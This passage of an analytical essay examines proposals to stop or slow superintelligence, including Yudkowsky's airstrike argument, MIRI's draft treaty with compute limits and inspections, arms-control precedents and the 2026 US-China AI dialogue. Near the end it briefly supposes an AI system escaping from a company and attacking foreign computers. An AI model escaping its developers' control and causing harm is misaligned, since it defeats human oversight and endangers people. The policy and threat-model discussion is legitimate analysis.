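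The strongest reason to expect restraint is the damage a war would do. Iraq and Syria could not destroy Israel, but China and the United States could do terrible damage to each other. In 1969 the Soviet Union held back from attacking China, even though China had only a few nuclear weapons. Before attacking, the country behind in AI would have to be convinced that waiting was more dangerous than nuclear war, and neither government has shown any sign of thinking so. Secret sabotage would be less risky, but if the target government discovered it, it could not be sure what would come next.

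Leaders' expectations about whether a conflict will happen anyway may change fastest. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states usually attacked the nuclear programs of countries they had already fought. The United States and China last fought each other directly in the Korean War of the 1950s, and in November 2026 their presidents were promising to cooperate on AI. A war over Taiwan would remove much of their restraint, and Delaney notes that attacking AI sites on American soil would then seem much less outlandish. The attackers would also have ordinary military reasons to hit data centers, as Russia and Ukraine did in 2026, whether or not they feared superintelligence.

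## Proposals for an international halt, agreed or enforced by force

Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival's AI project has gone too far. Some people who want to stop superintelligence would rather have governments agree on a limit first and use force only against a country that crosses it.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause their most advanced work for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in Time magazine, he called on governments to agree to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and limit the computing power anyone may use for training, with no exception for militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the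 agreement builds a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* quotes another passage, in which he ranks preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange if stopping large training runs required it.

Yudkowsky told critics that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to be completely open about what they would do, because the worst case would be a misunderstanding. For example, Russia might build a cluster and threaten to answer any attack with nuclear weapons, expecting the allies to back down, when they were frightened enough to bomb it anyway. Such mutual misjudgment is one of Fearon's reasons for war. A public warning is safer than a secret intention, but only if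 the other side believes it. A government that does not fear superintelligence might doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a computer cluster.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They propose a treaty that would put all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. The limit for unmonitored chips could be as low as eight of the best from 2024. Force would again be the last resort. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that, compared with its case for the danger, the book argues "far less fully" that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments must adopt it now. This gap matters because a reader could accept everything the book says about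 extinction and still think the treaty would cause a war without preventing superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject private violence. Under a treaty, every country knows in advance what will bring an attack and how to avoid one, whereas a lone attacker's victims have no such warning. Private attacks would also fail, since the attacked company's competitors would carry on. The Pirate Wires writer says he never believed people who called abortion murder but did not bomb clinics, and he is similarly suspicious of people who say they expect AI to kill everyone. But someone sincerely afraid of AI has no reason to plant a bomb that would not make him safer and would turn the public against the treaty he wants.

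One supporter warned readers, in a comment on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that wanting "international treaties with teeth" doesn't make other extreme ideas acceptable. The distinction is sound, but it is easier to maintain if you still think a treaty is possible.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI says that members of Congress have asked it what legislation would help. It answers with a sample treaty on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which it admits that "we are not policy experts". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest version. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its Executive Council. Each country would promise not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone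 on its territory from building it, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries that had not joined from building it.

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous AI, so the draft sets low limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
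| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to retrain a model older than the agreement | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

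Countries would have 120 days to move every large group of chips into facilities open to inspection. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and about two years to reach the upper one, so anyone cheating with a small hidden cluster would make little progress.

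That calculation assumes training methods stay the same. But the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. After four more years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would need about 1/81 as many, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research into better methods, which is its most intrusive measure. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

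Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centers, and governments would offer asylum to people who reported violations. If the Executive Council called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies, but inspections would be a weaker check than the draft's strict language about secret projects suggests.

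Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then escalate to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. These measures, called Protective Actions in Article XII of the draft, include military force as a last resort. According to the commentary, chips would be easier to disable if they were gathered in known facilities. Abecassis says "a key frame" for understanding the agreement is a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

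### Would enforcement start a war?

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his own policy would probably cause. A critic in the forum discussion added that the plan means attacking countries whether or not they signed anything. That makes war more likely, since a government that had never accepted the rule, and its allies, would see an airstrike as aggression. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the approval of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

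Defenders answer that an agreement removes the fear that leads to preventive attacks, because inspections keep either side from gaining a decisive lead. The draft's limits are also much clearer than MAIM's, since governments can count chips and, with access, measure a training run. The draft treats any unauthorized work above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a violator could not excuse it as a harmless experiment.

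Defenders of these proposals also expect force to be rare once the United States and China agree, and for most countries they are probably right. A country that refused to join would need thousands of advanced chips, and the coalition would control nearly all of the supply. Russia has nuclear weapons, but its AI industry is small and already short of chips, so other countries could hold it back without military strikes. Scher and colleagues estimate that after an American and Chinese halt, the next closest competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up, which would give sanctions time to work.

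The United States and China are the harder cases, because neither could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war. If one caught the other cheating, its most realistic response would be to restart its own AI projects, which would mean a return to a dangerous race but not a war. The draft concedes that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

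The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. A country that decided to break out could therefore expel the inspectors and start training at once, and its rival might have only weeks or months to decide whether to attack. Scher and colleagues consider destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they reject this as too costly to be politically realistic. Letting countries keep their chips makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also makes a crisis more dangerous if someone breaks it, because the other side has less warning.

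### How states have enforced arms control

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and violators would face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto because it expected to be outvoted. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

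Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union could not be sure the United States would ever disarm, and the United States could not be sure the Soviets would stay disarmed once the American bombs were gone. The plan's failure in 1946 led to an arms race. Some Americans called for a preventive attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but their government did not launch one. MIRI's draft avoids the dispute over the veto by giving each of the two strongest countries a veto, which would make it easier for them to sign but leaves nobody able to punish them. It would also ask the United States to give up its lead over China, as the Baruch Plan would eventually have asked it to give up its bombs.

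The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can go wrong when a powerful country does enforce the rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Inspectors found and destroyed much of what was left, but Iraq often obstructed them, and they left in 1998. They returned in November 2002 and by March 2003 had found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, without clear authorization from the Security Council, and found no stockpiles either. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the invasion and the years of fighting that followed.

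The invaders of Iraq had other motives, including the wish to remove Saddam Hussein, so enforcing disarmament was only one reason for the war. But the war still weakens the claim that verification removes fear, because the inspectors were right and the leaders who feared Iraq did not believe them. Saddam made this worse because he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Inspectors looking for AI would have a harder job, since they would have to rule out secret research as well as hidden machines.

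The inspections and sanctions of the 1990s had done most of the disarming of Iraq before the 2003 invasion, with only occasional airstrikes. The coalition could have avoided the war if it had trusted its own inspectors.

Most violators of arms agreements never face an invasion. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for numerical limits, because it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the other members did not use force to stop it. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and also built nuclear bombs.

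Defenders are therefore right that force would probably be rare, but part of the reason is that enforcers usually let violators get away with it. Many people consider the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, a success even though four nuclear powers are outside it. By MIRI's reasoning, a single failure to stop superintelligence could be fatal. A coalition that took this seriously would have to be stricter than nuclear enforcers have been, and would run a higher risk of war, probably with a country such as North Korea that has nuclear weapons and little to lose from sanctions.

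No government has adopted the draft. A conference published a version of it in July 2026, and Scher and colleagues (2026) still wrote in the abstract that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She did not want to wait until 2027, but a ban would need far more support than she had.

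### Slowing down instead of stopping

The proposals that attracted the most attention in 2026 were much milder and did not involve attacking anyone. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Employees of leading AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

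Amodei wants AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. He also wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits with government help, and he wants the United States to seek cooperation with China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he warns that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with secret cheating. He would keep American chip controls in place during the talks, which would protect the American lead but give China less reason to trust the offer.

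In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build it first and that companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears would think that slowing the race only delays the disaster.

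The new essay proposes an American law under which regulators could block dangerous models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to build its successor. Companies would also have to improve safety before they could train or release models above certain levels of ability. Amodei would let a government agency set those levels, whereas MIRI's draft gives figures. His approach could lead to better limits, since ability is what matters, but a foreign government would find ability much harder to check than a count of chips.

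Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to the fuller *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing AI development"), the leaders did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limits. OpenAI has also asked lawmakers whether competitors may legally agree to slow down, because antitrust law might treat such an agreement as a cartel.

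These steps may matter later, but there is little evidence that anyone has slowed down much. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The six-week delay to its next model came later and is short compared with that acceleration. In early December 2026, Amodei's proposed law was still an outline.

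President Trump has rejected slowing AI development. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also said that "we have to watch it". His administration has endorsed a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes steps similar to Amodei's plan for evaluators. An enforceable international halt would go further than this accord and would need Trump's support, despite his promise not to restrain AI.

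He has been more willing to talk to China. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese government's statement calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The American name therefore does not mean the two countries are negotiating a ban on superintelligence.

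Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes his hope that the US and China will share ways of testing advanced models before release. Before the Shenzhen summit, he warned that nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the summit, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. A warning channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. For example, if an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government.

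Under MIRI's draft, governments would begin with confidence-building and openness and add limits later. The dialogue could be that first step, but by early December the two countries had not announced any limit on training or any right to inspect each other's data centers, so there was no rule to enforce.

No government is publicly known to have threatened force to stop another country from building advanced AI. The closest case is Iran's wartime threat against the Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran made for other reasons.
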